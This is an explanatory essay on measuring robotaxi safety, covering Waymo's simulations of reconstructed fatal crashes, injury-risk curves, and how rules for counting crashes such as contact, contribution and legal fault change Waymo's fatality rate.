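A fleet must drive a very long way before its own fatal crashes are good evidence about its safety, so Waymo's researchers studied past fatal crashes involving human drivers. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used crashes from Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo ran driverless taxis. They simulated each crash with Waymo's system in place of one driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

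### From 107 crashes to 91 simulations

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained adequate records for 92 and dropped one because the road had since changed. They considered only the 166 parties who were among the first two to collide in each of the remaining 91 crashes. They excluded 56 that a Waymo car could not replace, mostly motorcyclists and pedestrians, and another 19 because Waymo had no suitable map of the route or the speed limit was above 45 mph. That left 91 drivers in 72 crashes.

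Of these drivers, 52 were "initiators", who made the unexpected move that led to the crash, and 39 were "responders", who had to react to someone else's. For example, a driver who turns left across oncoming traffic and collides with an approaching car is the initiator, regardless of who is legally at fault.

An outside engineering firm worked out the vehicles' paths and speeds from police reports, photographs, witness statements and any data the cars had recorded. The firm did not know that Waymo was involved or that anyone planned to simulate the crashes.

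If the original driver had been speeding, a simulated Waymo that kept to the limit would reach the intersection later and might avoid the crash only by luck. The researchers therefore timed the Waymo's approach so that it would collide with the other party if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other party, then let the software drive. The simulated other party never braked or swerved, even if the real one had. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

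### What the system avoided

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 91 | 84 | 4 | 3 |

Waymo's system avoided every crash when it replaced the initiator in simulation, but a sober, attentive person would have avoided most of them too. The human initiators had typically run a red light, turned without a safe gap or drifted out of their lane. Waymo's system avoided these crashes by obeying the signal, waiting or staying in its lane, and never needed to brake or steer urgently.

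The responder results are more informative, but they cover only 39 cases, so the confidence interval for the 82% runs from about 66% to 92%. The system avoided all ten crashes with pedestrians, nine of whom were crossing without the right of way. It avoided 32 crashes in total, 20 of them without hard braking or sharp steering. Scanlon and colleagues suggest this may be because the original drivers were distracted or because the reconstructions are inaccurate.

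In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, while in the four less severe ones, another driver turned left across its path. In those four, the estimated risk of a serious injury (MAIS 3 or more) fell from an average of 29% to 16%. It fell least, from 48% to 37%, in a crash where the Waymo was travelling at 35 mph on impact, compared with 43 mph for the human driver.

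Waymo said in *Replaying real life* (2021), a post for the public, that its system had avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes, excluding those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. With those included, the system avoided or mitigated 97% and avoided 92% outright. The 92% is the best single summary because a car in ordinary traffic can end up in either role.

### Limits of replaying human crashes

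Waymo tested its own system in its own simulator. Hiding the purpose from the engineering firm was a good safeguard, and using the worst of five runs and an opponent that didn't react made the test harder. However, the simulations made it easier by leaving out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the sensors' view, and by assuming average sensor performance. The recorded road conditions were also all dry. Each crash had essentially one reconstruction, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the avoided intersection crashes were near misses that could have been collisions at slightly different speeds.

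The comparison with the original drivers also favors Waymo's system. The researchers selected only crashes, so every original driver had crashed, and any replacement could do no worse at avoiding them. Some other human drivers would also have avoided crashing in the same situations.

The study tested software from February 2021. Waymo still cites the 100% and 82% figures on its safety page in 2026, but its cars now run newer software and drive on freeways, which the study's 45 mph limit excluded. The newer software is probably better, but the study didn't test it.

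The most serious limitation is that replaying human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only an automated car would make. It might misread an unusual object, stop where nobody expects it to or have a computer fault. Suppose that human drivers are in one fatal crash per 34 million miles, about the rate weighted to Waymo's cities, and that Waymo avoids 92% of such crashes. If its system also caused a new kind of fatal crash once every 100 million miles, the true reduction would be only 58%, but the replay would still show 92%.

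Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that Waymo looks for such failures by other means, including hazard analysis and simulated driving. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) likewise rejects relying on simulation alone. One difficulty it mentions is predicting how people would react to the automated car, since their reactions can determine whether a simulated encounter ends in a collision.

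### Later tests

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) addressed the lopsided comparison in a follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They compared Waymo's system with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watching the hazard. This is a harder benchmark than the average driver, because no real person drives so consistently.

| In 16 responder conflicts | Waymo's system | Attentive human model |
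|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence that Waymo's system avoids more crashes than an attentive person. The injury result is somewhat stronger, because Waymo's system had the lower risk in every case where the two could be compared. Much of the benefit in Chandler therefore seems to come from constant attention rather than superhuman reactions, which is still valuable because real drivers are often inattentive. The 16 conflicts match the 2021 study's 12 crashes avoided by urgent action plus its four less severe ones. The follow-up therefore probably reuses the same cases and may provide little evidence about newer software.

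*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. These cover far more situations than the 72 reconstructed crashes, but the system still only responds to hazards that someone else creates. Collision counts can still be misleading. In one case, a new software version slowed down where the previous one had passed closely, which was more cautious but resulted in an extra simulated collision.

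Waymo conducted all of these studies itself, and an outsider would need its software to repeat them. Researchers elsewhere have simulated similar crashes with generic automated cars. In work summarized by the airbag maker Autoliv, Mroz, Östling and colleagues examined five intersection crashes between an automated car and a human-driven one. A left turn across the path of an oncoming car was one of the two most severe, which is consistent with the Chandler crashes that Waymo's system could make less severe but not prevent.

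### Inferring deaths from milder crashes

A simpler way to estimate deaths is to assume that they fall by the same percentage as milder crashes. If one injury crash in 100 is fatal, and a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes, it should have 82% fewer fatal ones. This works only if the ratio of fatal crashes to injury crashes stays the same.

The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American industrial safety engineer. In the 1930s, he proposed that workplaces have about 300 near misses and 29 lesser injuries for every major injury, according to ISHN's *The safety triangle*. Yorio and Moore (2018) separate this theory into two claims: that such a ratio exists, and that mild and severe accidents have similar causes. The second matters more here because removing the causes of mild accidents will prevent severe ones only if they share those causes.

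*Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* uses Russian roulette to show that preventing minor injuries need not prevent deaths. A revolver has one live round, two blanks and three empty chambers. Removing one blank halves the powder burns but prevents no deaths. The paper also finds that the share of British road accidents classed as serious fell steadily from 1993 to 2003, while the share classed as slight rose. Changes in police grading could explain some of that shift. The share of fatal accidents stayed fairly constant, which suggests that the ratio of deaths to all injury accidents can be stable for a decade when the drivers are all human.

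Heinrich never studied traffic, but his theory influenced researchers who film ordinary drivers and use their near misses as a substitute for crashes. In *The Heterogeneity Principle*, Knipling and af Wåhlberg argue that this substitution is a mistake. In one such study of 100 cars, single-vehicle events made up 54% of crashes but 8% of near-crashes. They also cite an estimate that 3% of drivers in no-injury crashes were drowsy, compared with 8% in injury crashes and 15% in fatal ones. In South Australia, extreme or illegal behaviour featured in 66% of fatal car crashes but 18% of nonfatal ones.

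However, a study of mines found that less severe accidents helped predict a later death at the same mine, ISHN reports. A badly run mine presumably has more accidents of every kind. Milder crashes can likewise warn that a fleet has a problem, but reducing them by a given percentage does not necessarily reduce deaths by the same percentage.

### Why the ratio may differ for driverless cars

If drowsiness, alcohol and extreme speeding contribute more to fatal crashes than to mild ones, a system that avoids all three should reduce deaths by a larger percentage than injuries. A system that mainly avoided low-speed collisions would reduce injuries by a larger percentage than deaths.

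Waymo's reductions also differ by crash type, and some types are much deadlier than others. Michigan Auto Law's *National Safety Council Stats for Head On Collisions* (2025) reprints the National Safety Council's estimates for 2022, which include 3,400 deaths and 1,523,000 injuries in rear-end collisions, and 9,200 deaths and 180,000 injuries in collisions with pedestrians. The pedestrian collisions therefore caused 23 times as many deaths per injury as the rear-end collisions.

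The table applies these national ratios to six types of any-injury crash on Waymo's safety page. It treats each crash as one injury and matches Waymo's categories to the Council's as closely as possible.

| Crash type | Deaths per 1,000 injuries | Deaths implied at the human crash rate | Deaths implied by Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 51 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Single vehicle | 19 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
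| Cyclist | 11 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Intersection | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Side by side | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Front-to-rear | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | – | 9.5 | 0.8 |

Waymo has 85% fewer injury crashes of these six types, but the implied reduction in deaths is 91%. Its remaining crashes are mostly the least deadly kind, so a fixed ratio of deaths to injury crashes would understate its advantage. If Waymo's pedestrian and front-to-rear counts were swapped, it would still have 85% fewer injury crashes, but the implied reduction in deaths would be only 50%.

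This calculation still assumes a fixed ratio within each type. The few pedestrian crashes that a good system fails to avoid may be the fastest and most sudden. If they were three times as deadly as usual, the implied reduction in deaths would fall from 91% to 84%. But crashes involving a stationary car may be milder than others of their type. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of automated-vehicle crash reports, found that being stopped or parked was associated with no injury, while going straight or turning mattered more for predicting a minor injury. The implied deaths are therefore a rough guide to the effect of crash types and do not estimate how many people Waymo's cars have killed.

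### Change in speed and the risk of injury

Instead of relying on crash types, an analyst can estimate how violent each crash was. The usual measure is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a simple formula for two cars:

delta-V of car A = closing speed × mass of car B / (mass of A + mass of B)

If a two-tonne car and a 1.5-tonne car collide at a closing speed of 30 mph, the heavier car's delta-V is about 13 mph and the lighter car's is about 17 mph. The people in the lighter car are therefore at greater risk.

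An injury-risk curve converts delta-V into a probability of injury. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves for NHTSA to American crashes from 2010 to 2015. With D for delta-V in miles per hour, the curve for deaths is:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(8.9819 − 0.1603 × D))

Wang's curves give these risks for each occupant:

| Delta-V | Any injury | MAIS 3 or worse, including death | Death | Deaths per 1,000 people injured |
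|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 36% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 1.7 |
| 20 mph | 56% | 2.5% | 0.31% | 5.5 |
| 30 mph | 74% | 11% | 1.5% | 20 |
| 40 mph | 87% | 40% | 7.1% | 82 |

The last column is another reason to doubt a fixed ratio, since deaths per injury rise almost fiftyfold between 10 and 40 mph. An occupant's risk of death is about 114 times as high in a 40 mph crash as in a 10 mph crash. Adding up the risks for everyone in a fleet's crashes gives an expected number of deaths, even if nobody has died, and uses far more information than a count of zero or two deaths.

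The curves have weaknesses. Wang used only crashes in which a damaged passenger vehicle needed a tow, left out many cases with missing data, and had medical scores only for people in vehicles up to ten years old. The curve is especially unreliable at the low end, where it gives a 20% chance of injury at a delta-V of zero, which is plainly wrong for an ordinary scrape. *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, by McMurry, Cormier and colleagues, presents a more detailed model for automated cars that also accounts for the direction of impact, the vehicle and the occupant. It does not cover pedestrians or cyclists, for whom the car's delta-V is a poor guide to injury.

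A curve also cannot predict who will die in a particular crash. One fatal crash in Chandler had an estimated serious injury risk of only 11%. Scanlon and colleagues estimated serious injuries instead of deaths partly because deaths often have unusual causes, such as a victim's poor health.

Waymo has graded its crashes by injury risk since its early road tests. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. None of the collisions on those roads had an estimated risk of serious injury of 10% or more. On Wang's curve, a 10% risk corresponds to a delta-V of about 29 mph. Human drivers would probably also have had few crashes that severe over that distance.

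On its current safety page, Waymo gives only the share of reported collisions with a delta-V below 1 mph, which is 41% overall and ranges from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. Waymo acknowledges that nobody can yet estimate a comparable human figure with much certainty, so this share is not evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. It also doesn't show whether the other 59% mostly had a delta-V of 2 mph or 30 mph.

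A rise in the share of collisions with a delta-V below 1 mph would be ambiguous too. Suppose a fleet has 100 collisions, 41 of them below 1 mph. The share rises to 58% whether the fleet halves the other 59 or doubles those 41. If Waymo published the delta-V of every collision, outsiders could tell these cases apart and apply injury-risk curves to its vehicle crashes themselves.

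## Crashes that test which deaths and injuries count

Injury grades and delta-V describe how bad a crash was, but not whether it belongs in a fleet's record. A robotaxi may be waiting at a red light when a speeding car hits the queue, or it may cause a crash between two other cars without touching either. The choice of which crashes to include matters most for deaths, because a single crash can change the rate so much. Four rules are possible:

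- any contact: the fleet's car touched a person, vehicle or object in the crash
- any contribution: something the car did made the crash more likely or worse, even if it touched nothing
- primary cause: the car's behaviour was the main reason for the crash
- legal fault: the police or a court held the car's operator responsible

### Uber's test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, but an operator at the wheel was supposed to watch the road, so it was not driverless.

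Uber's cars had driven roughly 2 to 3 million miles in autonomous mode by then. One death in 3 million miles is 33 per 100 million miles, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 186. If the distance was 2 million miles, the rate is 50, with an interval from 1.3 to 279. Human drivers on surface streets are in about 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is inside both intervals. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had about a 5% chance of a fatal crash in 3 million miles. Several companies were testing cars at the time, so the chance that at least one of them would have an early fatal crash was higher.

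The rate is therefore weak evidence that Uber's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The crash investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which examines major transport accidents, was much more informative. It found a serious defect in Uber's software, which made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. An analyst who counted only deaths caused mainly by software, or only those for which the company was legally at fault, would record no deaths for Uber.

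### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over, according to Understanding AI. She survived, and the human driver fled.

Each severity measure would record the crash differently:

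| Measure | What goes into the record |
|---|---|
| Deaths | Nothing |
| KABCO | One grade for the woman, presumably A |
| MAIS | Her single worst injury, from whichever impact |
| Airbag crash | Probably nothing, since hitting a pedestrian seldom deploys an airbag |
| Tesla's "major" and "minor" collisions | Probably neither |
| Delta-V | Close to zero for the Cruise |
| Insurance | A bodily-injury claim, and a settlement if the operator pays one |

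None of these records would separate the first impact from the dragging. If the woman already had an A injury when she landed in front of the Cruise, the police would have given her the same grade whether or not the car then dragged her. Teoh and colleagues say the Cruise "likely further injured" her, but nobody has published how much of the harm came from each of the other car, the Cruise's impact and the dragging.

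That information matters because the software may be at fault for only part of a crash. Templeton (2026), in *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault*, considers Cruise blameless for hitting a pedestrian thrown in front of its car, but not for then dragging the pedestrian. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its account to the press and regulators. California suspended its driverless permit, and the company eventually shut down. A database that stores only the worst injury in each crash would not have exposed the omission, because the injury was serious with or without the dragging.

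A Waymo made almost the opposite mistake in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025. A teenager opened the door and got out while the car was travelling at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. His foot was not broken, so the injury would probably be a B or C on the police scale, which doesn't record how long the car was on his foot. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more cautious about moving after a crash because of what happened to Cruise.

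### Three deaths in crashes with Waymo cars

Templeton counts three deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars through August 2026. All three cars were empty.

The first crash happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, from Understanding AI, describes a Waymo that had stopped for a red light, as any other car would have, with another car stopped behind it. An SUV then ran into the back of the queue. The crash involved six cars, killed one person and injured five others. Waymo put the SUV's speed at about 98 mph, according to a local report quoted in Slashdot's *Bad Week for Unoccupied Waymo Cars*. NBC Bay Area reports that this was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

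The death in Tempe on September 14, 2025, is harder to classify. A Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Boing Boing (2025) cites Waymo's account that another vehicle hit the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove away. Yielding was right, and Templeton doesn't consider Waymo legally at fault. But he argues that the car could have noticed that the motorcycle was too close and not stopping, abandoned its turn and accelerated out of the way. Few human drivers would think of that in time. The crash counts if "contribution" includes anything the car could have done differently to prevent the death, but not if it includes only behaviour that was worse than a careful driver's.

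On the night of August 7, 2026, an SUV going 35 mph, 5 mph over the limit, hit a man crossing Maple Avenue in Dallas outside a crosswalk. The impact threw him about 30 feet, into the left rear side of a Waymo coming the other way. According to Waymo, its car had detected him from about 150 feet away and had slowed from 24 mph to 5 mph by the time he hit it. He died in hospital. Templeton reports that police found nobody at fault.

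Templeton thinks contact with a car moving at 5 mph is quite unlikely to have caused the fatal injuries. He is probably right, although the man was moving too, so his impact with the Waymo may have been harder than the car's speed suggests. Templeton also calculates that the car could have braked to a stop within 28 feet, well before it reached him. But pedestrians often cross partway and wait for a gap, and a car that stopped for all of them would create other hazards, including for the traffic behind it.

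News reports differ in how large a role they give the Waymo. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* explains that the first collision pushed the man into the Waymo, while Axios describes him as struck by an SUV "and then by a Waymo". Axios readers could easily picture a robotaxi running over a man lying in the road. The incident entry *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), which is marked as AI-generated, goes further by listing a fatal collision "involving" Waymo among the harms to which the cars' failings "directly contributed". It doesn't explain how they contributed to the death.

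### The same crashes under four rules

The next table adds two crashes in which nobody died. In October 2025, a driver going around a stopped Waymo on US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge hit a pickup truck, which fell onto the road below. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California.

| Crash | Worst injury | Any contact | Any contribution | Primary cause | Legal fault |
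|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Death | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the operator counts as part of the fleet | The operator's, not Uber's |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Serious | Yes | Yes | Of the dragging only | Not for the collision |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Death | Yes | No | No | No |
| Waymo, Tempe, 2025 | Death | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
| Waymo, US 101, 2025 | Possible | No | Yes | Arguable | Not known |
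| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Minor | Yes | Probably | Arguable | Not known |
| Waymo, Dallas, 2026 | Death | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |

Injury severity is a poor guide to Waymo's responsibility. Waymo's cars did little or nothing wrong in the three fatal crashes, but the car's driving is more questionable in the Santa Monica crash, where the child had only minor injuries. The car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and Waymo says a human driver could not have braked as quickly. But children were arriving at school, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. The crash led to a federal investigation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, places it inside a school zone, while Understanding AI places it 40 feet beyond one with a 15 mph limit. The location could affect any finding of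 legal fault, but not the child's injury grade.

### Waymo's death rate under each rule

A death rate has to use deaths and miles from the same places and dates. Waymo's published 271.3 million miles cover five areas through June 2026. The deaths in San Francisco and Tempe fall within those areas and dates, but the one in Dallas falls outside both.

| Rule | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Confidence interval |
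|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 2 | 0.74 | 0.09–2.66 |
| Any contribution, including Tempe | 1 | 0.37 | 0.01–2.05 |
| Primary cause | 0 | 0 | 0–1.36 |
| Legal fault | 0 | 0 | 0–1.36 |

That row would also be zero under the narrower reading of contribution. The intervals overlap so much that the choice of rule makes no statistically clear difference to the rate. The choice can still affect what an operator announces, because one that counts by fault can truthfully say that its cars have caused no deaths.

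The death rate also depends on the end date. Through September 2025, Waymo had two deaths by the contact rule in 127 million miles, or 1.6 per 100 million. By June 2026, the rate had fallen by more than half because the cars had driven another 144 million miles in those areas without a death. Calculating a rate right after a death, as news reports often do, tends to overstate it.

The 271.3 million miles don't include driving in Dallas, so adding the Dallas death to them would overstate the rate, at 1.11. At the pace of early 2026, the five areas would have reached about 290 million miles by the day of the crash. Three deaths over that distance give a rate of 1.0, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.0. The true rate would be lower, because Waymo's cars had also driven in Dallas and other new cities.

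### Matching the human benchmark to the rule

The two deaths in Waymo's figures happened in separate crashes, each involving one Waymo, so the contact count can be compared with the human rate of vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo's two fatal crashes compare with about 5 expected at the national surface-street rate for human drivers and about 8 at the rate weighted to Waymo's cities.

The top of Waymo's interval, 2.66 per 100 million miles, is slightly below the weighted benchmark of 2.9. By the contact rule, then, Waymo barely meets the usual standard for showing a lower fatal-crash rate in its cities. One more fatal crash would remove this result, and so would lowering the weighted benchmark by 10%. That benchmark is a rough estimate based mostly on 2022, when roads were deadlier. The national benchmark of 1.8 is well inside the interval.

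Comparing Waymo's zero deaths by fault with these human rates would be unfair, because the human rates include drivers who did nothing wrong. Suppose there are 100 fatal crashes, half with one vehicle and half with two, and one driver is at fault in each:

| Rule | Vehicles counted |
|---|---|
| Any contact | 150 |
| Legal fault | 100 |

A fleet with an average record would look a third safer than human drivers if its operator counted only the crashes that were the fleet's fault but applied the contact rule to human drivers. The error would be larger if some of the crashes were the fault of pedestrians or of nobody, as police found in Dallas.

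Counting only at-fault crashes could give stronger evidence for Waymo if the human benchmark counted them the same way. Leaving out crashes that were somebody else's fault removes much of the bad luck from the comparison. If two-thirds of the vehicles in human drivers' fatal crashes were at fault, as in this example, human drivers would be at fault in about 3.3 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance at the national rate. A fleet with that rate would have about a 4% chance of having no at-fault fatal crashes, compared with about a 14% chance of having two or fewer fatal crashes under the contact rule.

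The same example shows how much good driving alone can reduce a contact count. A fleet that was never at fault but was in other people's fatal crashes as often as human drivers are would still have a third of the human rate. Over 271.3 million miles, that would be 1.6 fatal crashes at the national rate or 2.6 at the weighted one, close to Waymo's two.

Templeton argues that judging robotaxis requires considering fault, although people who study crash statistics generally count every crash a vehicle is involved in. His argument is reasonable when the purpose is to find software defects, but using fault to compare fleets with human drivers has two serious problems.

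One problem with using fault is that somebody has to assign it, and the evidence is better for some crashes than for others. A Waymo records its surroundings from every side, while the account of a crash between two human drivers may come from the surviving driver. The law can be unclear even with good video. Understanding AI asked the law professor Bryant Walker Smith about a Waymo that another vehicle hit while it was stopped in a no-stopping zone. He said one could ask whether stopping there was lawful, or whether a taxi would have stopped there too. Waymo does not publish fault information because it considers fault a legal determination.

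A fault count also doesn't measure how well a system avoids crashes that other people's mistakes would cause. In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's system avoided 82% of the fatal crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. If it does anything like that on real roads, it saves lives in crashes for which it would not have been blamed, and only a count that includes those crashes can measure this benefit.

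### Why Waymo requires contact

Waymo uses contact as its test because its human benchmarks come from police databases, which do not include vehicles that nothing touched. A human driver may brake suddenly, cause a crash behind him and drive away without ever knowing about it, and his car won't be in the count. Federal rules require Waymo to report crashes that its car allegedly contributed to without contact, but counting those only for Waymo would make its rate look too high compared with the human benchmark.

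For the same reason, Waymo leaves out cars parked in a valid space, which police data treat as fixed objects. A car at the curb must be within 18 inches of it to count as validly parked. If another driver hits a properly parked Waymo, the crash does not count. It does count if the Waymo is double-parked or stopped in a traffic lane.

The rule leaves out few crashes overall. Understanding AI read Waymo's reports of 78 driverless crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag:

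| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |
| Nothing touched the Waymo | 2 |

In one of the two crashes without contact, a driver rear-ended a vehicle two places behind the Waymo, which played only a slight role. The Waymo played a much larger role in the other, the crash on US 101.

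A routing error had sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in the rain. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it over the next two minutes and 18 seconds. The next driver collided with the pickup. If the two people hurt in the crash had died, the contribution rule would have added two deaths to Waymo's count, and the contact rule would have added none. The comparison on Waymo's safety page would have excluded the crash in any case, because it covers only surface streets.

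This weakness of the contact rule matters because Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, for example by stopping in a bad place. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, as the company points out, but a stopped car can also cause crashes between people trying to avoid it. In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. Nobody crashed, but a passenger said the car stayed there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it.

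A software fault can also stop many cars at once. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers don't all stop at once, so the human benchmark has no equivalent. The simplest remedy is to publish crashes without contact as a separate list, which researchers could check for patterns even though they couldn't compare it with a human rate.

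### Crashes that only just touch a Waymo

The contact rule can also include injuries that happened before anything touched the Waymo. On July 26, 2026, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises Waymo's federal report, which lists a serious injury to the pedestrian, a moderate injury to one rider and a minor injury to another. Waymo grades a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the sequence, so the pedestrian's injury counts even though the Waymo played no part in it. The headline *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026) nevertheless presented the Waymo as the cause and a driver as the victim. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reported Waymo's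 account that the other car had swerved into the Waymo's path.

In Miami Beach that month, a driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. The cyclist was seriously injured, and the Waymo had no reported damage, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If the bicycle had stopped a few feet short, there would have been no contact with the Waymo to count. For now, the crash does not affect Waymo's published comparison, which covers five areas that do not include Miami.

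A crash can also count twice, because Waymo's rate counts vehicles. On November 16, 2026, a speeding car in Phoenix hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another stopped Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. This crash adds two entries to Waymo's count. The human benchmark also counts vehicles, which keeps the comparison fair. A rate of injured people per mile would instead tend to fall as the fleet grew, because more crashes would involve two of its cars and the same victims would be spread over more of its miles.

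If police grade the worst injuries in Los Angeles and Phoenix as A or K, these two crashes will add three entries to the three serious crashes that Waymo had through June. If the fleet kept up its recent pace, human drivers would have had about 76 serious crashes over the same distance by the end of November. Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would then fall from 95% to 92% if nothing else were added, although by the available accounts none of the three cars did anything to cause the injuries.
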